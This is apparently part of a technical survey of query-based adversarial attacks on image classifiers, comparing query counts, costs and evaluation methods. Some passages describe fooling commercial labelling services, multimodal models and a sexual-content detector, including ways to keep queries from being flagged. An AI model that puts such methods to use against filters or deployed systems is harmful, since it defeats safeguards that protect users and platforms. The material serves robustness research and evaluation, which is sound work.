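In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet pictures, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 2.30 after 5,000. The Boundary Attack's was 31.95 after 5,000. Under the L-infinity norm, HopSkipJump's median was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so fewer than half of the pictures were within ABCAttack's bound of 0.05. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median of 0.091 even after 20,000 queries.

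### Searching over directions

Cheng and colleagues' attack, OPT, uses another way to get a usable number from labels. For a given direction θ, it measures the distance f(θ) from the original image to the point where the label changes. This distance usually varies continuously with θ, so the attacker can minimise it with the same gradient-estimation methods used on scores. OPT doesn't need a differentiable model, and Cheng's team also used it on gradient-boosted decision trees.

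However, each value of f(θ) requires a binary search. At ten queries per search, comparing 200 random directions takes 2,000 queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) cuts this to one query per direction by finding only whether the distance to the boundary increases or decreases, not by how much. If the label changes at distance 12 along θ, the attacker submits the picture at distance 12 along a slightly different direction. A wrong label means the boundary is closer in that direction, and a right label means it is farther away.

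*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate and searches along rays for the L-infinity norm. It considers only directions that move every value up or down by the same amount, the corners that Square Attack also uses. It starts with a plus for every value and flips the signs of halves, quarters and ever smaller blocks, much as SignHunter does with scores. After each flip, it makes one query at the shortest distance found so far. It runs a binary search to measure the new, shorter distance only if the label at that point is wrong.

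Two later attacks refine this. ADBA compares two flips at a time without measuring exact distances. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces DPAttack, which starts from a blocky pattern based on the picture's frequencies and flips whole patches of equal sign. With 500 queries to a vision transformer, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of pictures from the usual all-plus start and 77.0% from DPAttack's pattern. Flipping whole patches raised this to 85.5%, so the pattern helps mainly when the search keeps its patches whole.

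The same paper compares the three attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, at a bound of 0.05.

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 1,000 | Average queries, budget 5,000 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 89.5% | 522 | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 93.5% | 249 | 102 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 97.5% | 180 | 39 |

All three succeed on every picture within 5,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses the scores, averaged 73 queries with a median of 11 on the same architecture and bound. Hiding the scores therefore means an untargeted attack needs a few times as many queries, but does little to stop it.

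HopSkipJump's success rates in that comparison, 20.5% within 1,000 queries and 21.0% within 5,000, are hard to believe. Its inventors measured a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, and Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, got the median down to 8/255, or 0.031, in 3,591. With either median, more than half of the pictures are within 0.05. The rerun may have used the L2 version of the attack.

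### Adding momentum to ray search

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, keep Sign-OPT's way of measuring slopes and change where the attack measures them. Their ARS-OPT stores the current direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates past steps. In each round it mixes the two into a "lookahead" direction,

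lookahead = (1 − α) × θ + α × m,

estimates the gradient there, and uses the estimate to update both θ and m. The weight α follows from the convergence proof.

The update of m needs a gradient estimate that is right on average. The raw estimate is much too short because a few random directions capture very little of the gradient, so ARS-OPT has to multiply it by about 2,100 when it uses 200 directions on a 299-by-299 picture. PARS-OPT adds gradients from substitute models to the random directions. The suffix "-S" marks versions that search a grid of 56 by 56 pixels.

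Xu's team prove that the remaining error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance f(θ) is smooth and convex, but f(θ) depends only on the direction of θ, not its length. A convex function with that property has to be constant, so the theorem is only a reason to try momentum. To see why it is constant, write any vector as a weighted average of one vector along the best direction and one along some other direction. Rescaling these two vectors doesn't change their f values, but it lets the weight on the best direction be as close to 1 as we like, so convexity prevents f from rising above its minimum.

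The experiments cover 13 earlier methods, 1,000 ImageNet pictures and two main target classifiers. The table shows mean L2 distances for the competing methods that allow the fairest comparisons, after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
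| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | smaller search space | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT-S | smaller search space | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | two substitutes | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | two substitutes | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Some version of the new attack has a smaller distance than all 13 rivals in all four columns, but on untargeted Inception-v4 it leads by only 0.07. In that column, momentum contributes almost nothing. Plain ARS-OPT has a larger distance than Sign-OPT, ARS-OPT-S has a larger distance than QEBA, and most of the improvement comes from the smaller space or the substitutes. In targeted attacks and on Swin, momentum makes a clear difference with or without the smaller space or the substitutes. RayS isn't among the 13 because it doesn't minimise the L2 norm.

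### When a few scores come back

Many services return only the most likely labels and their scores, which is usually enough for an untargeted attack. The top label and its score are enough for ABCAttack, which minimises the true class's probability. The service returns that probability as long as the true class ranks first, and the attack has succeeded once another class does. The top two scores give the margin, so untargeted Square Attack also works without changes.

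Targeted attacks are harder because the system doesn't return the target's score until the target is among the listed classes. An attacker can instead start from a picture of the target class and move towards the original while keeping the target in the list. With labels alone, an attacker can also construct a score, for example by submitting many noisy copies of a picture and counting how many get the target label. Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients from such proxy scores, but each score takes many queries, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found HopSkipJump more efficient than this method.

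Scores can also be coarse. Debenedetti's team tested a commercial detector of sexual content that grades each picture from 1 to 5, which gives an attacker little more information than a label would.

### Tests on commercial services

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models from the company Clarifai, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but they gave the attack only the top name. They show five successful attacks per model but don't report query counts or a success rate. Most of the perturbations had a root-mean-square size of 8 to 25 levels out of 255, far larger than on ImageNet networks, and some were slightly noticeable.

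More recent tests measure the number of queries. The January 2026 paper on DPAttack reports tests on four image-labelling services, using ImageNet pictures and with access to only the predicted label. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Service | ADBA, bound 0.05 | DPAttack, bound 0.05 | ADBA, bound 0.1 | DPAttack, bound 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 | 100%, 20 | 99%, 70 | 100%, 16 |
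| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 | 100%, 19 | 68%, 26 | 100%, 16 |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 | 75%, 20 | 56%, 35 | 97%, 16 |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 | 90%, 20 | 80%, 27 | 99%, 16 |

This version of DPAttack spends about 15 queries per picture on choosing a block size, so an average of 16 to 20 queries means it usually succeeded almost as soon as it had chosen. ADBA's low averages outside Imagga suggest a limit of around 50 queries. On ResNet-50, ADBA's success rate rises from 22.5% at 50 queries to 93.5% at 1,000, so it might have caught up on these services with a higher limit.

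Success is also easier on a labelling service than on ImageNet's fixed list of classes. The service has tens of thousands of overlapping labels, so changing the top label from "dog" to "pet" may count as a success even though the service has made no mistake. Guo and colleagues used a stricter test for SimBA on Google's service, requiring the attack to remove all of the top three labels. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 pictures against Baidu's top three categories. That attack starts from a perturbation computed on a substitute model, and this perturbation often succeeded before the attack had finished its queries.

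A good starting point from a substitute model can save most of the queries in a label-only attack. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), such a starting point cut an existing attack's average on ResNet-50 from 10,522 queries to 2,350, at a perturbation bound of 16/255. Half of the images needed 12 queries or fewer.

### Fees, rate limits and rounding

*From Head to Tail* (2025) puts the price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. At $0.001, a Square Attack that takes 73 queries costs about seven cents. Repeating ABCAttack's main ImageNet experiment, with 500 pictures and a budget of 30,000 queries each, would cost about $2,700, more than half of it on the 50 pictures where the attack fails. The Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would cost $1,200 per picture. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used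 only three to five pictures because of high fees.

Large models that take both pictures and text cost a similar amount to query. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) estimates the cost of 121 queries at $0.154 for GPT-5, $0.207 for Gemini-3.5-Flash and $0.213 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 0.13 to 0.18 cents per query. With 61 queries per picture, its attack succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-5, 79% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 59% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An older query attack with the same number of queries succeeded at most 1% of the time. These success rates don't carry over to plain classifiers.

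Rate limits can matter more than fees. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists 20 calls per minute on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face and 10 per second by default on paid tiers. Commercial plans for Face++ start at about three per second. The ABCAttack experiment would take just over three days at 10 calls per second and 95 days at 20 per minute. Square Attack can't use the full rate because it needs each answer before it can make the next picture, whereas HopSkipJump can send its hundred or more random copies together.

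A service also processes the picture before classifying it. Shrinking a large photograph blends neighbouring pixels, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Pixels also take only whole levels, which limits how finely an attack can measure distances. RayS usually measures them to within 0.001, but Debenedetti's team had to use 1/255 on the commercial detector. A flip then counts as progress only if it shortens the distance by a full level. They think this is why the detector was harder to fool than their other targets. They report a median distance of 32/255 for it, four times the 8/255 they used elsewhere, and the changes were noticeable.

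### Queries that the system flags

A filter for harmful pictures doesn't treat all queries alike. An accepted picture costs the sender almost nothing, but one that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a cost with two parts:

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of being flagged

They measured both counts on ImageNet, treating the original class as the flagged class. The table shows median queries on a ResNet-50.

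| Attack | Distance to reach | All queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Score-based attacks do worse by this measure because they start from the original picture and stop at the first wrong label. If the true class is the flagged one, an untargeted attack that checks every answer gets all its queries flagged except the last.

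Binary search is wasteful here too, because about half its queries land on the flagged side. An attacker can instead start at the misclassified picture and approach the boundary in small steps, so that only the last query gets flagged. In the blending example above, with a tolerance of 0.001, the options compare as follows.

| Search | All queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 |
| Steps of 0.03, then steps of 0.001 | 35 | 2 |
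| Steps of 0.001 throughout | 701 | 1 |

On 200 pictures sent to the commercial detector, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A version that searches in steps needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under the cost formula, the stepwise version has the lower total cost once a flag adds about as much cost as the query itself. Debenedetti's team guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flag actually adds between 1,000 and 10,000 times the cost of a query.

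For L2 attacks, the trade-off between flagged queries and total queries is much worse. The most discreet version of HopSkipJump tested cuts flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but makes hundreds of times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts both the boundary search and the gradient estimate to how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one.

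*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The 79 flagged queries on the commercial detector may also be too many, since Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations. The detector was a paid interface meant to receive such pictures, with no penalty for sending them, so the test measured how many queries would be flagged but not whether an attacker could send that many without being stopped.

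## Comparing query costs with gradient-based attacks

An evaluator who has a model's weights can attack it with true gradients or with queries alone. Published figures for the two approaches are hard to compare because white-box attacks are usually measured in iterations and query attacks in submitted images. Attacks that estimate gradients from queries are measured in the same unit as ABCAttack, but their figures come from different images, budgets and settings.

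### What a white-box attack costs

Each iteration of PGD takes a forward pass to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Auto-PGD, a version developed by Croce and Hein, also takes one of each per iteration. Its step size starts at twice the perturbation bound and is halved at fixed checkpoints if progress has stalled. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. A longer run spaces them further apart, so Auto-PGD, like Square Attack and ABCAttack, strictly needs a separate run for each budget.

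Croce and Hein's standard test suite, AutoAttack, combines two versions of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The table shows how many queries the attacks use on an image that withstands all of them.

| Part of AutoAttack | Runs | Iterations per run | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, any wrong label | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
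| Auto-PGD, nine target labels in turn | 9 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine target labels in turn | 9 | 100 | at least 900 | at least 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as many multiplications as a forward pass, so the three gradient attacks require at least as much computation as 5,700 forward passes. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, uses 5,000 forward passes and may account for nearly half of the suite's computation.

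Evaluators often restart PGD from new random points, which multiplies the number of gradient steps. One CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 52.81% in its developers' own tests, which used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack gave 52.84% on the same model with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. An earlier evaluation of some defended MNIST models used up to 10,000 restarts. Adding steps to each run may help little, since Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small.

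The amount of computation per iteration also varies. The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each iteration, which usually takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. AutoAttack uses the targeted version for this reason. Croce and Hein found that targeted Auto-PGD produced more adversarial examples than untargeted Auto-PGD on 35 of 36 models for datasets other than MNIST. But they ran the targeted version nine times per image and the untargeted version five times, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

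*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. A counter wrapped around the model stops the attack when its query budget runs out, and the benchmark keeps the best adversarial example found by then, whereas many attack programs return only the last one. The team tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks and found five programming errors and large differences between implementations of the same attack.

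To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against perturbation size and measure the area A under the curve. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The score is

(ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack and A* is the area for an imaginary attack that matches the best result of all the tested attacks on every image. ε₀ is the perturbation size at which this imaginary attack has fooled the model on every image. Suppose the model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack has found for them are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. An attack that finds 0.01 for the first, 0.03 for the second and nothing for the third has an area of 0.0233, compared with 0.02 for the imaginary attack. Its score is (0.03 − 0.0233) / (0.03 − 0.02), or about 0.67. The score covers a range of perturbation bounds at once. It doesn't include cost,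 which the benchmark controls by giving every attack the same maximum number of passes.

### Why a query and a gradient step are different units

A query to an ImageNet classifier returns at most 1,000 scores, while a backward pass returns the gradient with respect to every input value. Estimating these gradients by finite differences for a 100-step PGD attack on Inception-v3 would take about 54 million queries. ABCAttack needs far fewer because it does not estimate the gradient.

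Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can compare queries and gradient steps by the computation they take. A hundred PGD steps take about as much computation as 300 forward passes, or 300 queries. On Inception-v3, Square Attack averages only 197 queries, while ABCAttack averages about nine times 300. Cao and colleagues report that ABCAttack takes an average of 3.17 minutes per image, or about 0.07 seconds per query. At that speed, 100 PGD steps would take about 20 seconds.

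The conversion doesn't help an attacker who pays a service for each image, because the service doesn't offer backward passes. Such an attacker should compare the cost of a query attack with the cost of other query attacks, or with the cost of obtaining a substitute model and computing gradients on it.

The disadvantage of attacking without the gradient depends heavily on the target network. Croce and Hein tested both kinds of attack on an ImageNet network trained to resist small perturbations. At a bound of 4/255, one 100-step run of Auto-PGD, which uses the gradient, cut the network's accuracy from 63.4% to 31.0%, a success rate of 51%. Square Attack, which uses only queries, cut it to 46.8% with 5,000 queries, a success rate of 26%. On images that withstood both attacks, Square Attack did about 17 times as much computation. But on an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same bound, Square Attack fails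 on only 0.3% of images with a limit of 10,000 queries.

*BlackboxBench* compares the paths of PGD and natural evolution strategies (NES) through the space of images in targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. Plotted in two dimensions, PGD's path loops and crosses itself near the decision boundary, while the NES path is a smooth curve. *BlackboxBench* attributes PGD's higher success to its ability to compute the direction that NES has to estimate. This explanation is surely right, but the plots are weak evidence for it because they use t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together but can distort longer distances and the shape of a path.

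### Gradient estimation at the same bound

ABCAttack uses several hundred times fewer queries than ZOO, but ZOO keeps working after its first success and ends with a much smaller perturbation. A fairer comparison is with attacks that stop at the first adversarial example within a bound of 0.05. Andriushchenko and colleagues list six of these on Inception-v3, including two DFO attacks, which use evolution strategies on a grid of tiles. The attacks in the first six rows below have a budget of 10,000 queries, and those in the ABCAttack rows have 30,000. The last column is calculated from the failure rate, the average and the budget.

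| Attack | Failures | Average, successes only | Median, successes only | Average, failures counted at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1,264 |
| Parsimonious attack | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | 861 |
| DFO, continuous | 0.8% | 630 | 259 | 705 |
| DFO, discrete | 2.3% | 424 | 20 | 644 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 566 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 226 |
| ABCAttack, 299-pixel input | 10.0% | 2,759 | not reported | 5,483 |
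| ABCAttack, 224-pixel input | 1.6% | 899 | not reported | 1,365 |

With the standard 299-pixel input, ABCAttack has the highest failure rate and the highest average number of queries. Several differences between the studies could explain part of the gap.

A limit of 10,000 queries per image would lower ABCAttack's average query count but raise its failure rate. Its successful attacks averaged 2,759 queries and took at most about 30,000 each. If the search itself stayed the same, a limit of 10,000 would therefore give an average of between 1,800 and 3,500 queries per image, including failures. The figure of 1,800 assumes that most successes came almost immediately and the rest took the full 30,000. Even under this implausibly favourable assumption, ABCAttack would use more queries than Bandits, which averaged 1,264.

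Input size could matter more. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't state the size they used for Inception-v3, and at 224 pixels ABCAttack comes close to Bandits. But ABCAttack averaged 1,839 queries on VGG-16, which also takes 224-pixel images. On a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, an extra step that rescales values inside the network, Bandits averaged 394, SignHunter 95 and Square Attack 31. These are different networks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that input size isn't the whole explanation.

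The weights may differ too. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the pretrained networks supplied with the PyTorch software library, while Cao and colleagues name the architecture but not the source of its weights. The studies also used different image samples, one of 1,000 images and the other of 500. Chance alone would typically move a 10% failure rate on 500 images by about 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to matter here.

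ABCAttack may have performed worse because it minimises the true class's probability instead of the margin. A similar choice of loss lowered Square Attack's success rate by nearly 14 percentage points in Tariolle and Yger's test. An effect of that size could account for most of ABCAttack's failures on Inception-v3, but nobody appears to have run ABCAttack with the margin.

Repeated tests of the same attack give some idea of how much such differences usually matter. The Bandits code skipped a preprocessing step when it selected the correctly classified images, so it chose the wrong set. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the error, Bandits' average query count on Inception-v3 fell from 1,117 to 957, and its failure rate on VGG-16 fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. SignHunter's average was about a fifth lower in their tests than originally reported, and Square Attack's was about a tenth higher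 in Wang's. These differences in average query count are much smaller than the one between ABCAttack and Bandits, since ABCAttack's average is nearly three times as high.

ABCAttack therefore probably needs more queries than Bandits on a standard Inception-v3, though the published figures don't establish how many more. The parsimonious attack and Square Attack are also gradient-free but use fewer queries than Bandits, so the figures don't show that gradient-free search is inherently worse.

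### How averages over successes mislead

Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 images with an average of 500 queries. Attack B succeeds on the same 90 with an average of 400, and on the other 10 after 5,000 queries each. B is clearly better, but its average over all its successes is higher, at (90 × 400 + 10 × 5,000) / 100 = 860 queries.

Counting each failed attack as having used the full query budget corrects the ranking. With a budget of 10,000 queries, A averages 1,450 per image and B still averages 860. The gap depends on the budget, though. With a budget of 5,000, A would average 950.

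This reversal also occurs in real results. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on Inception-v3 with an L2 bound of 5, SimBA averaged 651 queries and failed on 35.5% of the images, while Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1%. On the images where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352. Square Attack's overall average is higher because it also includes difficult images on which at least one of the other two attacks failed.

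A shared-success comparison like this one is useful, but it leaves out those difficult images. For attacks A and B, it would show 500 against 400 queries but omit B's ten extra successes, so it should always appear next to the success rates. Adding a weak attack can also shrink the shared set until only easy images remain.

A few images that need many queries affect the median less than the average, so the median may not reflect them. The discrete DFO attack has a median of 20 queries on Inception-v3, slightly better than Square Attack's 24, but its average is more than twice Square Attack's and it fails more often. If the median is taken over all images, with failures ranked above every success, it doesn't improve when an attack fails on hard images.

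A success curve, which plots the share of images solved against the number of queries, shows all of this information except which images each attack solved. The area above the curve, up to the query budget, equals the average number of queries per image when each failure counts as the full budget. For example, if all of A's successes took 500 queries, the area would be 500 × 1 + 9,500 × 0.1 = 1,450.

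In the curves from Andriushchenko and colleagues' paper, Square Attack's lead on Inception-v3 is largest between 100 and 1,000 queries, where it succeeds more often than the other attacks by over ten percentage points. By 10,000 queries nearly all the others have caught up, so the final success rates alone would make the attacks look almost equivalent. An evaluator should publish the curve of success rate against queries and the median query count over all images. If the attacks' success rates differ, the evaluator should also compare query counts on the images where every attack succeeded.

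### What the BlackboxBench comparison found

The 2025 version of *BlackboxBench* avoids many of the differences between studies by running 29 query attacks, 16 score-based and 13 decision-based, in one program. The program divides every attack into four stages: choosing a starting image, querying the model, proposing a change and deciding whether to keep it. The attacks use the same images, target networks and limits, and share the code around these stages.

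The benchmark covers targeted and untargeted attacks under the L2 norm, with a bound of 3, and the L-infinity norm, with a bound of 0.03. It uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with six target networks, and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with eight. Five of the 14 networks were trained to resist attacks. Targeted attacks are allowed 100,000 queries instead of 10,000 because most of them would fail on every image with the lower limit. The target class is the one the model ranks in the middle for that image.

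Each attack uses the settings its inventors recommended or, where they gave none, settings that the benchmark's team searched for and found to work. This is fairer than using a library's default settings, but attacks whose inventors tuned them on similar networks may still have an advantage.

MCG ranks first among the score-based attacks, with PRGF close behind. CISA ranks first among the decision-based attacks in all four combinations of norm and target. All three use substitute models, and the query counts do not include the resources those models require. Among score-based attacks without a substitute model, Square Attack is the best random search method, and SignHunter is the best method that the benchmark classifies as gradient estimation. RayS is the best random search method that uses only labels.

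The benchmark doesn't include ABCAttack, ZOO, GenAttack or AdversarialPSO, so it doesn't directly show how ABCAttack compares with the attacks it tested. The averages and medians it reports cover only successful attacks.

*BlackboxBench* also varied the perturbation bound, and concluded that MCG, PRGF and two other attacks that use substitute models do better than the rest at every bound. The figures in its text support this less clearly. At 1/255, MCG has the highest success rate, 31%, but Square Attack also reaches 31%. At 32/255, every attack except NES succeeds on all images, and NES succeeds on 79%. At a very loose bound, attacks can therefore be compared by query count, but their success rates are almost uninformative.

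To check whether 1,000 ImageNet images are enough, the benchmark's team repeated the tests on five random samples, again with one image per class. The ranking stayed the same and the overall results changed little, though results for single images varied widely, even within a class. With a budget of 10,000 queries per image and failed attacks counted as 10,000, the standard deviation of an average over 1,000 images due to sampling is at most 10,000 / (2 × √1,000), or about 158 queries. For ABCAttack's 500 images and budget of 30,000, the limit is about 671 queries.

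Some images require many queries with nearly every attack. *BlackboxBench* attributes this to their distance from the decision boundary, based on pictures of the boundary around easy, medium and hard images. The explanation is plausible, but each picture shows only a flat slice through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, and the nearest point on the boundary could easily lie outside that slice. A stronger test would use white-box attacks to find the smallest successful perturbation for each image, as Cinà and colleagues do, and check whether its size predicts the number of queries.

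The effect of image size is also unsettled. *BlackboxBench* found that attacks succeed less often on smaller images when the L-infinity bound stays the same. A smaller image gives an attacker fewer values to change, so the changes can have less combined effect on the score. ABCAttack showed the opposite pattern on Inception-v3, but the *BlackboxBench* result makes it less likely that the smaller search space explains that pattern.

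*BlackboxBench* compares architectures by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, and treats a higher ratio as a sign of robustness. By this measure, it finds ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3's ratio sometimes matches or exceeds those of ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, for example against Bandits and the parsimonious attack. The benchmark's visualizations show smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries for the harder networks, but cover only three randomly chosen images.

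The ratio can also rank networks incorrectly, because dividing by the success rate doesn't fully make up for leaving failures out of the average. Suppose the results for attacks A and B came from one attack on two networks. The first network would have a ratio of 500 / 0.9 = 556 and the second 860 / 1.0 = 860. The second would look more robust, although the attack fooled it on every image and needed fewer queries on the 90 images where it fooled both networks.

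### A checklist for a claimed query count

1. Check the norm, the bound and the pixel scale, and whether the attack stops at its first success or goes on to shrink the perturbation.
2. Find out what the authors counted. An iteration may take several queries, and the total should include the starting population and any queries used to choose settings. A counter around the model settles the matter.
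3. Look for the budget and the failure rate. If the average covers successes only, multiply it by the success rate, then add the failure rate times the budget.
4. Prefer a success curve to any single number. If the paper has none, look for a median over all images and a comparison on images that every attack solved.
5. Identify the exact network, including its weights, input size and preprocessing. "Inception-v3" alone leaves room for a threefold difference in ABCAttack's average.
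6. Check how many images the authors used, how they chose them, and whether they excluded those the network already misclassified.
7. Note what the classifier returned and which loss the attack minimised. Results with full scores don't carry over to a service that returns only labels.
8. Ask whether the attack had help from a substitute model or a pretrained image generator, and what that help cost.
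9. See whether the authors reran the competing attacks or copied old figures. Reruns need the same images, bound and budget, and sensible settings for every attack.
10. Look for repeated runs. Square Attack's average barely changes between random seeds on an ordinary ResNet-50. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, however, it had a standard deviation of 47 queries around a mean of 299, so a small difference between two single runs there would mean little.

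## Testing classifiers that have defences

A defence can lower an attack's success rate by leaving fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation bound or by making them harder to find. In the second case, the protection lasts only until someone tries a better search method.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. Rounding nearly always removes a tiny change, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack, which moves values by 0.10 at a time under a bound of 0.05, shifts each rounded value by a full level. This changes the scores, so a search that compares them still works. ZOO would fail like PGD, because its probing step of 0.0001 also rounds away.

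Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several attacks on an MNIST network that Aleksander Madry's group had trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations. They used an L2 bound instead, with 10,000 queries for each query attack. The table shows the network's accuracy after the attacks.

| Attack | L2 bound 2.0 | L2 bound 2.5 | L2 bound 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
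| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a bound of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts leaves 36.0% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack leaves 2.4%. An attack's failure on an image doesn't show that the network is robust on that image, so the network's robust accuracy is at most the lowest figure, 2.4%. Each tenfold increase in PGD restarts removes another 15 to 18 percentage points of accuracy at this bound, which suggests that the gradient often fails to lead PGD to an adversarial image and that success depends on a lucky starting point.

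SignHunter does worse than PGD because it spreads its perturbation evenly across the image. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it can change each pixel of a 784-pixel digit by only 2.5 / √784, or about 0.09, and Madry's group had trained the network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Testing with a query attack can therefore overestimate robustness as badly as testing with a white-box attack can.

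Square Attack also did well against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two training methods that discourage large or widely differing logits. On MNIST, with an L-infinity bound of 0.3, one run of PGD reduced accuracy to 62.4% and 70.6%, respectively. PGD with up to 10,000 restarts reduced it to 4.1% and 5.0%, and one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 6.1% and 2.6%.

Masking can also arise by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of using the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5.0% for the same network trained normally. The L2 bound was 7.0, equivalent to shifting every value by 0.126, and high accuracy at such a loose bound is suspicious. Adversarial examples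 made on the normal network reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.3%, so PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

Under AutoAttack, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 12.0% and 11.6%. These figures are probably the accuracies left after all four attacks combined, although Zou and colleagues attribute them to Square Attack alone. The accuracies in their table never rise from one attack to the next, and FAB's exactly repeat the previous ones, as they would if the results were cumulative. Auto-PGD alone had already closed most of the gap between the networks, leaving them at 16.7% and 15.4%, so a better gradient attack can sometimes overcome masking too.

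### Why adversarial training resists both kinds of attack

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning. At each step, the training program alters a batch of images to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. It is looking for weights w that

minimise the average over images of max L_train(f_w(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

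where L_train is the training loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The gradients can stay perfectly usable. What changes is the decision boundary, which moves further from the training images. If no adversarial example exists within the bound, neither a gradient nor a clever search will find one.

One sign that a network is robust is that very different attacks reduce its accuracy to about the same level. On Madry's MNIST network, under the L-infinity bound of 0.3 that it was trained for, the best white-box attack left 88.13% accuracy and Square Attack left 88.25%. Square Attack needed up to a million queries per image to reach that figure, in 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. On a second network, trained with a related method called TRADES, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, below the previous lowest known figure of 93.33%.

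Proofs of robustness, where they exist, are stronger evidence than attack results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. The trade-off is a clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, of only 44.73%.

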